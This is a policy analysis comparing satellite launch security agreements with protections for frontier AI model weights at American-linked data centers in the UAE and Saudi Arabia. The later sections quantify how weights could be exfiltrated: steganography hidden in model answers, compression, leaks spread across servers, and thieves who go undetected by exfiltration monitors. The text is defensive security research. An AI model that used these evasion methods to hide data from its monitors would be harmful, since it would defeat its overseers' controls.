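The European Union's Galileo navigation satellites contain classified equipment. Europe had no suitable rocket of its own ready to launch some of them in 2024, so it turned to an American launch company. The European Union's *security procedures for the launch of Galileo satellites from United States' territory* (2024), which the two sides signed on March 25, 2024, put Europe in the position American satellite owners had been in elsewhere, launching sensitive equipment from another country's territory.

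Many of the protections are familiar. Europe's equipment stays in secure zones under a security officer from the European Space Agency. Normally, only that officer and other designated Europeans have access to anything classified. Europeans can use their own encrypted communications and run video cameras. If a satellite is lost, they may join the search, store the debris under their officer's supervision and take it home. American investigators may inspect the debris, but anything beyond a visual inspection should follow consultations with Europe.

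But the United States kept more freedom as a host than it has usually allowed others. American customs officers decide for themselves whether to inspect Galileo equipment, though they must contact the European officer and, where practicable, let the officer attend. The European officer can ask for a pause while diplomats talk, and the customs service "would expect to accommodate such a request" unless life or national security is in immediate danger. American officials may enter a secure zone to check safety, security or environmental compliance, or to enforce criminal law. They must give reasonable notice, but in urgent cases or for law enforcement they can exclude the European officer.

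These terms are closer to Australia's side arrangement than to the Baikonur agreement, under which aircraft passed through customs unopened. They suggest that a host with strong courts, police and customs services will not give up all authority over a foreign asset, even for an ally. Europe could not easily demand more because it needed the launches.

If the European officer suspects a security breach on the launch base, American base security investigates and sends Europe a full report. Europe thus depends on the host to investigate breaches that the host's own people might have committed, but investigators may examine the European equipment only with the European Commission's permission.

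The agreement is weaker outside the launch base. Before launch, a satellite may be kept in a private company's preparation building, where Europe's protection comes mainly from contracts. The two governments acknowledged that a breach there would raise "complex and unique jurisdictional challenges," and the United States promised only to make its best efforts to help investigate. The agreement expires on January 1, 2027, unless the two sides extend it.

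## American AI sites in the Gulf and the rules that govern them

The launch agreements with Britain, New Zealand and Australia are public and specify who may enter a building or pick up wreckage. The largest American AI projects abroad, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, are harder to assess because the governments and companies have kept most of the security terms private. U.S. rules on sending model weights abroad have also changed several times since January 2025, and as of December 2026, no published rule deals specifically with model weights.

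### The Abu Dhabi campus

On May 15, 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the American and UAE governments announced a campus of AI data centers that would draw five gigawatts of power. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), described a first data center of one gigawatt and called the project the largest of its kind outside the United States. The project was part of a new framework, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The White House said the UAE had agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, with protections against the diversion of American technology.

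G42, a state-backed AI firm in Abu Dhabi, is in charge of construction. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. G42 builds the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, and two American companies, OpenAI and the cloud provider Oracle, operate it. At Xichang, too, the host supplied the site and Americans handled the sensitive equipment, but the Americans went home after a few weeks, whereas G42 will be OpenAI's landlord for as long as the cluster runs.

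American rules required a license for every sale of advanced chips to the UAE, and G42 did not get a large license until November 2025. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), the Commerce Department approved 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors for G42 and the Saudi company Humain, enough to fill a 100-megawatt data center in each country. The UAE's share would supply a tenth of Stargate UAE and a fiftieth of the campus. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year. By July 2026 it had received only a "first batch" of undisclosed size.

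The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and Iran attacked data centers in the Gulf. By September the UAE was quietly revising the campus in response, according to six people quoted in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) described the new design as a network of smaller, hardened sites in place of a single campus of ten square miles. Dispersal makes the project harder to destroy in one attack, but it also creates more sites to guard, and in the 1990s the US Air Force struggled to staff even one launch site with enough monitors.

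Construction continued during the war. In October, G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts to be operating by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). On December 8, Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the first phase, two buildings for those 200 megawatts, was complete, but public reporting has not established how many chips are running there.

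It is also unclear whether OpenAI has put the weights of its closed models in Abu Dhabi. It will have to if it wants to serve them from there, because a chip can run a model only when the weights are in the machine's memory. (OpenAI could use the site for other work first.)

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi with the government, sovereign investment institutions and energy companies, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If they joined, Abu Dhabi would be OpenAI's investor, customer and landlord, though after a single round Gulf funds would own far less of OpenAI than foreign companies once owned of Loral.

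### Microsoft, G42 and the Saudi projects

In April 2024, a year before the campus, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies said they had given the U.S. and UAE governments binding assurances about security. The press also reported at the time that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations, which mattered because G42 reportedly had ties to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company.

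The best public evidence on whether closed American models are already in the UAE also comes from Microsoft. Smith wrote in November 2025 that the company was using its licensed chips there to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft itself. If so, copies of some closed models were in the country a year before G42 finished the first Stargate buildings, though they may not have included the developers' newest models.

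The main company in Saudi Arabia is Humain, backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. It once spoke of buying 600,000 chips over three years. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and some government services reportedly run on them, according to Just Security. In November 2025, Musk's xAI agreed with Humain to put a 500-megawatt data center in the kingdom, which would make xAI a second American developer with a large Gulf site. By September 2026 Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and still planned more than six gigawatts of capacity, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

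The Commerce Department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the chip licenses of November 2025 but did not publish the details. It also reportedly used licensing to obtain investment, withholding approvals for the UAE until the Emiratis fulfilled their promises to invest in the United States.

| Project | Published | Reported | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus and Stargate UAE | American operators for the first gigawatt; UAE pledge against diversion; existence of conditions on chips | Emirati promise that G42 will become mostly American-owned | Text of the conditions; who may enter; whether closed weights are on site |
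| Microsoft and G42 | Binding assurances to both governments; Microsoft's seat on the board | Removal of Chinese equipment | Full text of the assurances |
| Humain | Existence of conditions on chips | Government services running on the first chips | Text of the conditions; terms for any American models |

An outsider could not use the published terms to judge a site's guards, badges or logs. The launch agreements with China were public and specific, yet monitors still found doors open and visitors unescorted. The secret terms may be strict, and there are good reasons to hide some of them, such as camera layouts. But nobody outside the governments and companies can compare what happens on site with what the parties agreed.

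### The control on weights and its repeal

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the EAR, published the first American control on model weights on January 15, 2025, days before President Biden left office. It was part of the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide system for licensing advanced chips. The control applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding. It exempted open-weight models, since anyone can download them.

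To get a sense of that threshold, suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and each completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Reaching the threshold would take:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds

That is about 29 days. In early 2025 only a handful of developers could do this, so the control was aimed at frontier models.

The rule gave these weights their own entry on the control list, 4E091, and continued to control them outside the United States. A company abroad that trained such a model on chips made with American technology would also have had to comply. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* also describes a warning to American cloud providers about training a large model for a foreign company's American subsidiary and then handing over the weights. An American developer sending frontier weights to the Gulf would have needed a license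 unless an exception applied.

In May 2025, on the eve of Trump's trip to the Gulf, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when the bureau formally removed it and confirmed in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it had never enforced the rule. The bureau also removed entry 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

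The remaining controls depend mostly on who receives the weights. Exporters still need licenses to deal with embargoed countries, blacklisted companies and certain military users, and the Commerce Department can impose a license requirement on a particular company by letter. These controls would not ordinarily apply to an American developer that copies a closed model to its own servers in Abu Dhabi. Helping to attach a satellite to a foreign rocket, by contrast, still requires a State Department license.

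### The order to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it needed a license to export its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company. The Commerce Department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). This one applied to every foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

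Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to reports described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had warned officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write attack code. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other models shared them. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

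The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On June 26, Lutnick exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5, and on July 1, Anthropic restored both models. Lutnick announced that the June 12 controls "are withdrawn," according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The legal theory behind the letter matters for overseas sites even though the letter is no longer in effect. Mayer Brown noted that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also treated remote use of the model as an export. Three Commerce advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the department's website, had taken the opposite view of cloud software. If letting a foreigner type a question to a model counts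 as an export, it hardly matters whether the server is in Virginia or Abu Dhabi. Under the older view, the relevant export would be moving the weights to Abu Dhabi.

The department's authority is uncertain. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress, would let the department regulate remote access to controlled items, which would be unnecessary if it clearly had that power. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing that it went beyond what the law allows.

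An American company obeyed the order the same day. The order would have been much less useful against a host government. If that government had already copied the weights from a data center on its territory, a letter to the developer could not have retrieved them.

An executive order from earlier that month had set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine frontier models before release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare), argued that the order and the pressure on companies together amounted to a licensing system in practice. By October the administration had not released the framework, and Conner listed as an open question whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to a host like the UAE, which may ask for early access as a condition of hosting.

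### The UAE's new status and the November rule

In July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the favored category that includes longstanding NATO allies. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported for Reuters that the UAE government and approved companies could get advanced chips without licenses. The approved companies included G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42, and American firms such as Amazon and xAI. The same rule also eased exports of commercial satellites and spacecraft. The department cited, among other reasons, the UAE's help against Iran, including a "key role" in the American and Israeli campaign.

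Just Security concluded that G42 now had almost unlimited access to American AI technology and could host frontier models without the security conditions on earlier shipments. This seems right for G42, because Washington had attached those conditions to the license, and G42 no longer needed one. A similar gap had left three of Hughes's launches from China without monitors. The conclusion is somewhat too broad for the UAE as a whole. A CNBC report, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), noted that the department would only "favorably review" applications involving MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI investor, so MGX still had to apply.

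One of the lost conditions had limited Chinese companies' use of Gulf data centers over the internet. The department restored a similar limit in November. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows they will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. A data center's owner or operator also needs a license if it takes on such customers later.

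"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, a small fraction of the chips in a 100-megawatt data center. Data centers that already exceed the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Shopping and social media recommendation systems are exempt.

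The rule also required licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. G42 can therefore buy American chips more easily than a Singaporean firm can. Saudi Arabia did not get the UAE's upgrade and still needs licenses.

If a country tolerates evasion, the department may lower its export status, blacklist companies or restrict imports. These penalties give the UAE a reason to prevent evasion, but they are too severe to use for small lapses, as was the Pentagon's power to stop a launch in the 1990s. The November rule covers who uses the chips but does not set standards for guarding the closed models that run on them.

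### The dispute over Gulf sites

American officials who support the Gulf projects argue that a security agreement and a policy of "trust but verify" are enough. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said in June 2025 that advanced chips come in racks eight feet tall that weigh two tons, so nobody can smuggle them out in a briefcase, and an inspector can check that they are still there.

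This argument works well for racks but not for weights, because an inspector could count every rack correctly without learning whether someone had copied a file. It also fails for computing power, which a Chinese customer can use without moving a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged this in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), saying that its new rule should keep companies from getting around limits on physical shipments by computing remotely.

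Supporters also say that the Gulf states would buy Chinese technology if the United States refused to sell. State Department officials made a similar argument for Chinese launches in 1988. The strength of this argument depends on the terms Washington obtains, and in 1988 China had to sign the safeguards agreement before it could launch American satellites. In July 2026, according to Just Security, the UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments in return for its upgrade, though Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become mostly American-owned.

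Critics worry most about the UAE's relationship with China, and members of Congress have repeated American intelligence agencies' warnings about it. An article in Just Security warned that protecting model weights from cyber theft may become harder because Washington now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. The article also objected that the UAE would gain influence over American AI policy, and that this dependence would grow with each new data center.

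Some criticism concerns financial ties between the UAE and the families of Trump and Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. Before the chip approvals of November 2025, the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture that the two families had founded. MGX later used that venture's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the Binance exchange. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for Lutnick to testify about the July rule. The ties give people a reason to doubt Washington's willingness to punish a host that breaks its word, which is the main remaining safeguard, but they do not show that the Gulf sites are insecure.

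Gulf governments reject the idea that easier exports mean weaker security. The UAE welcomed its new US export status as a boost to trade, technology and defense cooperation (Ata 2026, *UAE welcomes US decision to upgrade its export control classification*). Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, said the upgrade would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on it inaccurate (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The upgrade could have that effect if Emirati companies take more care with security to avoid losing the status. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants to sell AI services abroad, and foreign customers would presumably leave a company with a reputation for leaks.

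The Gulf states are also keeping other options open, which reduces their need to accept American terms. MGX has put more money into a Paris data center whose anchor is the French AI developer Mistral, and the Saudi oil company Aramco has invested in a French quantum computing firm.

No theft of model weights from a Gulf site is publicly known. That is weak evidence of security, since the large sites are new and a theft could go unnoticed.

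### The strikes of March 2026

On March 1, 2026, Iranian strikes hit three Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. Amazon's servers in both countries were still offline in July, when the ceasefire collapsed and Iranian missiles hit its sites in Bahrain again, according to Just Security. Iran's Revolutionary Guard had also released a video threatening the Stargate campus.

The launch agreements guard against the host and careless Americans. They cover crashes and debris but not an attack by a third country, and no promise from Abu Dhabi could have prevented Iran's attack. American ownership may have increased the risk. Gulf leaders had hoped that hosting American AI would tie the United States to their defense, but the data centers were among Iran's first targets in a war that the United States had helped start.

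The immediate losses from a missile strike on a data center are chips and service, not the model, because the developer keeps copies elsewhere. A strike can also weaken the protection of whatever survives, since firefighters, police and repair crews have to enter the damaged building quickly. Australia and the United States planned for such emergencies at launch sites by writing officials' access into export licenses in advance. No comparable terms are public for the Gulf data centers. A satellite owner who expects a war can also fly the satellite home from the launch site, but a gigawatt of installed hardware cannot be evacuated that way.

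War also drives away the people who run a site. One report estimated that only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI workforce had studied in the country, compared with more than 90 percent in Israel, so most of the UAE's specialists could leave fairly easily. Losing them would hurt security as well as business, as the turnover among monitors in China showed.

Before the war, the UAE took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data center, slightly less than the two years typical in the United States. The Just Security article models how the fighting would affect that advantage. It assumes a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 percent of the capital cost each year. Under those assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. The insurance alone would cost $150 million a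 year for a $30 billion project.

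## Whether launch safeguards can protect model weights

Because most of the terms for the Gulf sites are secret, a hypothetical site is a better test of the launch rules. Suppose a company backed by a friendly government owns a data center, and an American developer uses it to run a closed frontier model for customers in the region. The model has two trillion weights of one byte each, so the file is 2 terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The host supplies the electricity, cooling and fiber-optic lines. The developer trains its models in the United States and uses this site only for inference. Suppose also that the two governments sign an agreement like the one Britain signed with the United States in 2020, but covering a data center instead of a launch site.

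### The launch rules in a data center

The server hall would be a segregated area that only people with American-issued badges could enter. This rule suits a data center better than a launch site. Chinese workers had to lift the satellite onto the rocket, but the host's power cables, cooling pipes and fiber can all end at the wall of the hall, so its workers would not need to go inside. The rule would stop a host technician from removing a drive or attaching a device to a server, but not an intruder who reached the servers over the network from another country. The host would also have put up the building, so its contractors could have hidden listening devices in the walls before any Americans arrived.

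*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft that security engineers from AI developers helped to shape, proposes a room with much stricter security. It borrows from the US government's standard for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell without windows, and shielding blocks the radio signals that electronic equipment gives off. Everyone enters through interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind someone else. Developers have to plan such a facility years in advance, which is a problem if they are moving into a building that the host has already finished.

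The 1988 agreement with China required Americans to control access to the satellite at all hours. The draft standard similarly requires at least two authorized people in the protected area at all times. Keeping one pair there takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness. The staff would keep host personnel away from the servers and notice a broken lock. They would be less useful against a colleague, and no use against an employee in California whose account can read the weights. Administrators can do most of their work remotely, so the employees who most need monitoring may never enter the building.

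Defense Department monitors could check badges, seals and visitor logs, as they do at a launch, if the Pentagon sent enough of them, which it failed to do in China. But nobody can read a million tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Instead of sitting in on technical meetings, the monitors would examine records of who changed the software, who opened the weights and how much data left the building, using software to flag unusual activity. This would catch careless or clumsy behavior but would probably miss stolen data hidden in ordinary answers.

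Encryption would protect model weights in transit better than the seals used on satellite shipments. A seal only shows that someone has opened a container, while encryption keeps them from reading the contents. The servers would still need physical seals, because someone could alter them on the way. Thiergart and colleagues also want X-ray examination and electrical tests of critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterward. They warn that a change made at the chip factory could let an attacker bypass every other protection, and even these checks might miss such a change.

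The control plan would limit what the host learns to the form, fit and function data of a data center, such as floor loads, power draw, heat and network connections. The Defense Technology Security Administration's launch guidelines ask exporters, in only a few lines, to describe their controls on computers, external drives and remote access. Those controls would make up most of a data center's plan. The developer can also build many of the rules into the machines. Hughes employees apparently never read their security plan for the first Australian launch, but a server that blocks unapproved software enforces the rule even if no one has read it. The draft standard requires every machine that handles the weights to block unapproved software, and it requires a second person's approval for sensitive operations. The remaining risks are a flaw in an approved program and two insiders working together.

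The launch agreements also require the host to return debris and leftover equipment. At a data center, this would cover broken drives, retired servers and whatever survived a fire or a missile strike. If the drives hold only encrypted data, the owner can make them unreadable by destroying the key, so a missing drive would matter less than a missing piece of a satellite. But the rule cannot undo a theft, because a host that has copied the weights can return every drive and still have the model.

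### How long a copy takes

The file contains 16 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, which is modest for a large data center, sending it would take:

(2 × 10^12 bytes × 8) ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 1,600 seconds

Sending the file would take about 27 minutes. Monitors in China recorded unescorted visits of up to an hour and a half, long enough to send it three times.

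The site doesn't need such a fast outgoing connection to serve its customers. If it answers with a million tokens a second and each token takes four bytes, its useful traffic is 4 megabytes a second. At that speed the same file would take:

2 × 10^12 bytes ÷ (4 × 10^6 bytes per second) = 500,000 seconds

The owner can install a device that lets no more than 4 megabytes a second out of the building, whatever the computers inside are doing. At that rate, 2 terabytes of weights would take 5.8 days to send. The owner doesn't need to know how a thief would attack for this limit to apply. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes through its connection. The launch rules contain a weak version of this idea, requiring foreigners who photograph a satellite to follow the manufacturer's limits on distance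 and image resolution.

Without a cap on outgoing bandwidth, a thief could finish copying the weights before anyone looked at an alarm. With a cap, a thief who used the whole connection would need almost six days, and customers would complain within minutes because their answers could not get through. To avoid this, the thief would have to use only a small share of the bandwidth. At 1 percent, the copy would take about 19 months.

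The cap has to cover the whole building, because limits on individual machines might not catch a leak spread across many of them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the example of an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and has each one leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. The device that enforces the cap also has to sit inside the American-controlled hall, or the host could run a cable around it. Without a guarded hall, the cap would be easy to avoid, since it does nothing to stop a person from walking out with the weights on a drive.

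The cap also protects less at a busy site. Thiergart and colleagues assume that a model is much larger than the output that has to leave, but this site would send out 2 terabytes of legitimate answers every six days. To make a theft take at least six months, the owner would have to lower the cap to about 130 kilobytes a second, which allows only 32,000 tokens a second, or 3 percent of the site's traffic.

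Compression can help both the owner and the thief. Ordinary text compresses very well and weights usually do not, so the owner could compress the model's answers and lower the limit. If the answers shrank to a quarter of their size, a thief using the whole connection would need 23 days instead of 5.8. But a thief may accept a slightly damaged copy, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that heavy compression makes stealing weights easier. If a thief could shrink the file to a tenth of its size, the theft would take about 2.3 days instead of 23.

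*Haiku to Opus* also suggests having a weaker model write the text and ask the most capable model short questions. The developer could then keep the best weights in the United States and host the weaker model abroad. Thieves abroad could steal only the weaker model, though customers might notice the difference in quality.

### Data hidden in ordinary answers

A patient thief who controlled a server could hide the weights in its answers. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from a list of likely ones, partly at random. Someone who controls those choices can use them to encode a message, and the customer sees only normal text. Hiding data this way is called steganography.

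Rinberg and colleagues developed a check for data hidden in a model's answers. A server chooses tokens at random using a starting number called a seed. A separate, trusted machine that has the seed, the prompt and the answer can run the same model and test whether an honest server would have chosen the same tokens. Tiny differences in arithmetic between machines cause some honest mismatches, so a thief can still hide a little data among them. On the largest model they tested, with 30 billion parameters, the check left less than 0.5 percent of the traffic available for hidden data. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model from a site that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. The trusted machine needs its own copy of the weights, but the developer could keep the machine in the United States and send it a sample of answers to check.

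The table applies these limits to the 2-terabyte file, assuming the check would work as well on a model more than 60 times larger. The last row uses an October 2026 result about thieves who know the seed.

| Traffic the thief can use | Bytes per second | Whole file | File shrunk to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped 10-gigabit connection | 1.25 billion | 27 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
| Everything under the cap | 4 million | 5.8 days | 14 hours |
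| 1 percent of capped traffic | 40,000 | 1.6 years | 58 days |
| 0.5 percent, with answers checked | 20,000 | 3.2 years | 116 days |
| 0.03 bits per token | 3,750 | 17 years | 1.7 years |

A theft that takes three years is nearly harmless because better models will be available by then, but one that takes four months could still be worthwhile. The check is therefore useful, but how useful depends on how far a thief can compress the file, which the owner cannot control.

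*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a version of the check that can run after every answer while keeping the chance of any false alarm low. It quickly caught attackers who did not know the seed, but some who knew the seed went undetected throughout the 250-answer test while sending a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would have to go undetected for 17 years to steal this file, and each further answer would give the detector more evidence.

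A typical encryption key is only 256 bits long. At 0.03 bits per token, it would leak in about 8,500 tokens, probably a few dozen answers, which this site produces in under a hundredth of a second. If the host already had the encrypted file, perhaps from a drive it had taken, it could then use the key to decrypt it. No traffic cap is low enough to prevent that, so the keys themselves need protection.

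### Keys kept in the United States

A satellite had to be in working order at the launch site, where anyone who got near it could study it. But a developer can encrypt model weights before they leave the United States and keep the key there. When a server at the overseas site starts up, it requests the key from a computer in the United States, which can release or withhold it.

That decision relies on a remote check called attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each chip. As the server starts, its hardware records which software has loaded and signs the record with the identity key. The American computer verifies the signature and compares the record with a list of approved software. If both checks pass, it sends the decryption key in a form that only that chip can read. The chip then decrypts the weights in its own protected memory, which the rest of the server cannot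 read. The industry calls this combination of attestation and protection of data during use "confidential computing."

With this arrangement, nobody at the site ever holds the key. It also does some of a monitor's work more reliably, because the computer in the United States can repeat the check every hour with no risk of a monitor falling asleep. But the check shows only which chip and software are running, not whether someone has opened the server's case.

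Physical access is the main weakness. Chips have to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, so an attacker who has the machine can look for places where the data is exposed. Thiergart and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code, and that manufacturers' security claims exclude physical attacks. Researchers with physical access have already defeated some hardware protections of this kind. An attacker may also be able to combine operations that approved software permits in a way that releases data. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, removes the need to trust the main processor, but new hardware security features take years to reach commercial chips.

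The developer can also stop releasing decryption keys, for example after a coup or a broken promise. The drives in the host's building would then hold unreadable data, and any server that restarted could not load the model. A server already running would be more dangerous, because the weights would stay in its memory while the power stayed on. The developer could program each server to erase the weights unless it received new permission every hour.

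With a short deadline, a damaged undersea cable would shut down the service. A one-week deadline would make the service more reliable, but a host that seized the building would then have working machines for a week. The host would also worry that its hospitals or ministries might come to rely on a model that Washington could have switched off, as happened to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

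Even so, withholding decryption keys is a much stronger response than any available under the launch agreements. When the United States suspended an export license, the satellite stayed where it was. Without the key, the host cannot use the model weights unless it has already made a readable copy.

### The published security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines the five security levels usually used to judge such protections. Level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and level 2 can stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals. Level 3 is meant to stop cybercrime groups and insiders. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the most capable state cyber services, and level 5 could plausibly stop most of their top-priority operations. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights, according to a summary of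 the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

The hypothetical site would need at least level 4, because the host and its other partners have intelligence services. A leading frontier model might well be a top priority for some of those services, which would call for level 5. Thiergart and colleagues describe a level 5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft is meant to let developers reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

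But the site could not meet the draft even with unlimited money. The draft is meant mainly for developers who use AI to do AI research internally, so it prohibits any connection between the protected network and the outside world. A data center that sells a model's answers to the public needs such a connection. It could still adopt parts of the draft, such as the sealed room and the hardware limit on outgoing data.

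Anthropic has published more than most about what its protections cover. When it strengthened them in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including a preliminary limit on outgoing data, and said they were aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers other than states. The same month, it narrowed the standard. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its coverage, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, according to Anthropic's record of the changes. This gap is important for an overseas site because a host government could put pressure on people who work there.

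In August 2026, Anthropic still treated sophisticated insiders, and states with chains of previously unknown software flaws, as out of scope, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog post about the report. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, including itself, could stop them. It listed ten controls, such as limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to weights and restrictions on where cloud storage can be. It redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which. It also expected the problem to get harder as developers add computing capacity from providers with uneven security. That would include developers expanding abroad in a hurry.

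According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and fewer people and programs have permanent access to systems that hold weights. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. In October it reported that it had tested how its work would run on an isolated network and planned to put some inference systems in isolated environments soon. It also reported that it had begun signing its internal token traffic and had built a prototype that checks real answers against a specific set of weights. The prototype did not include physical security of the same standard, and Anthropic has since added data center physical security to the goals it hopes to meet by July 2027.

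Those are the protections a foreign site would need most, and Anthropic, a leading developer, is still working on them at home. It says it cannot promise any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers.

Other developers are harder to place on the scale. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and weights published by FAR.AI, the speaker said that nobody had publicly stated the developers' levels and that he or she could only estimate them. There is a little evidence about host companies. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* reports that American researchers toured a G42 data center in late 2024. G42 and Microsoft told them that its controls matched ordinary American commercial standards, and the researchers found nothing to contradict this. But they doubted that commercial controls in either the United States or the UAE would be enough as state attackers improved.

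### Satellites and weights compared

Guards in China struggled to stay careful during launch campaigns that lasted a few weeks, and a data center would need guarding for years. Any one model would be at risk for less time, because developers replace models often and old ones are worth less to a thief. But each replacement would bring new weights to protect, so the staff could not relax as they could after a launch.

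Intelsat 708 was a single satellite, whereas a busy site would hold many copies of the weights, and the developer would have others elsewhere. A thief needs only one copy and would look for the worst-guarded one, so strict rules at the overseas site would achieve little if a copy in another country or at the developer's own offices were easier to steal. The speaker in *Security* said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops, though developers were likely to keep them increasingly in data centers.

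Having several copies also helps the developer, who can erase every copy at the site at the first sign of trouble and send a new one later, though this interrupts service. Loral could not destroy its satellite over a lapse such as a door left open. Erasing the copies would be a proportionate response to a suspicious event, and the launch agreements had no comparable step between a complaint and the loss of a license.

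Stealing weights may leave no trace, as SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024, but a short look inside a satellite might not have left one either. Someone who had studied a satellite, though, would still have needed years of engineering to build one, while someone with the weights needs only chips to run the model. About 25 of Nvidia's H100s have enough memory to hold this model. H100s are small enough to smuggle, according to Brookings. The first sign of the theft might be a rival's service that resembles the owner's.

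A host that owns the building can use its legal powers as well as covert theft to get the weights. Its courts could order the American staff to hand them over, forcing the staff to break either local law or the agreement. Keeping the keys in the United States would help a great deal against such an order, because the staff would have no keys to surrender. The host could instead seize the servers while they were running, which would give its specialists the best conditions for a physical attack. It could also threaten the developer's other business in the country to make the developer give in.

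China could have seized an American satellite, because the launch site was inside an army base. It had good reason not to, since it would have gained one satellite and lost its American launch business. A country hosting a data center would have a similar reason not to seize model weights, and perhaps a stronger one if its AI industry depended on American chips. But it might expect to get away with secretly copying the weights, which would be worth more than a satellite.

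### The case for the precedent

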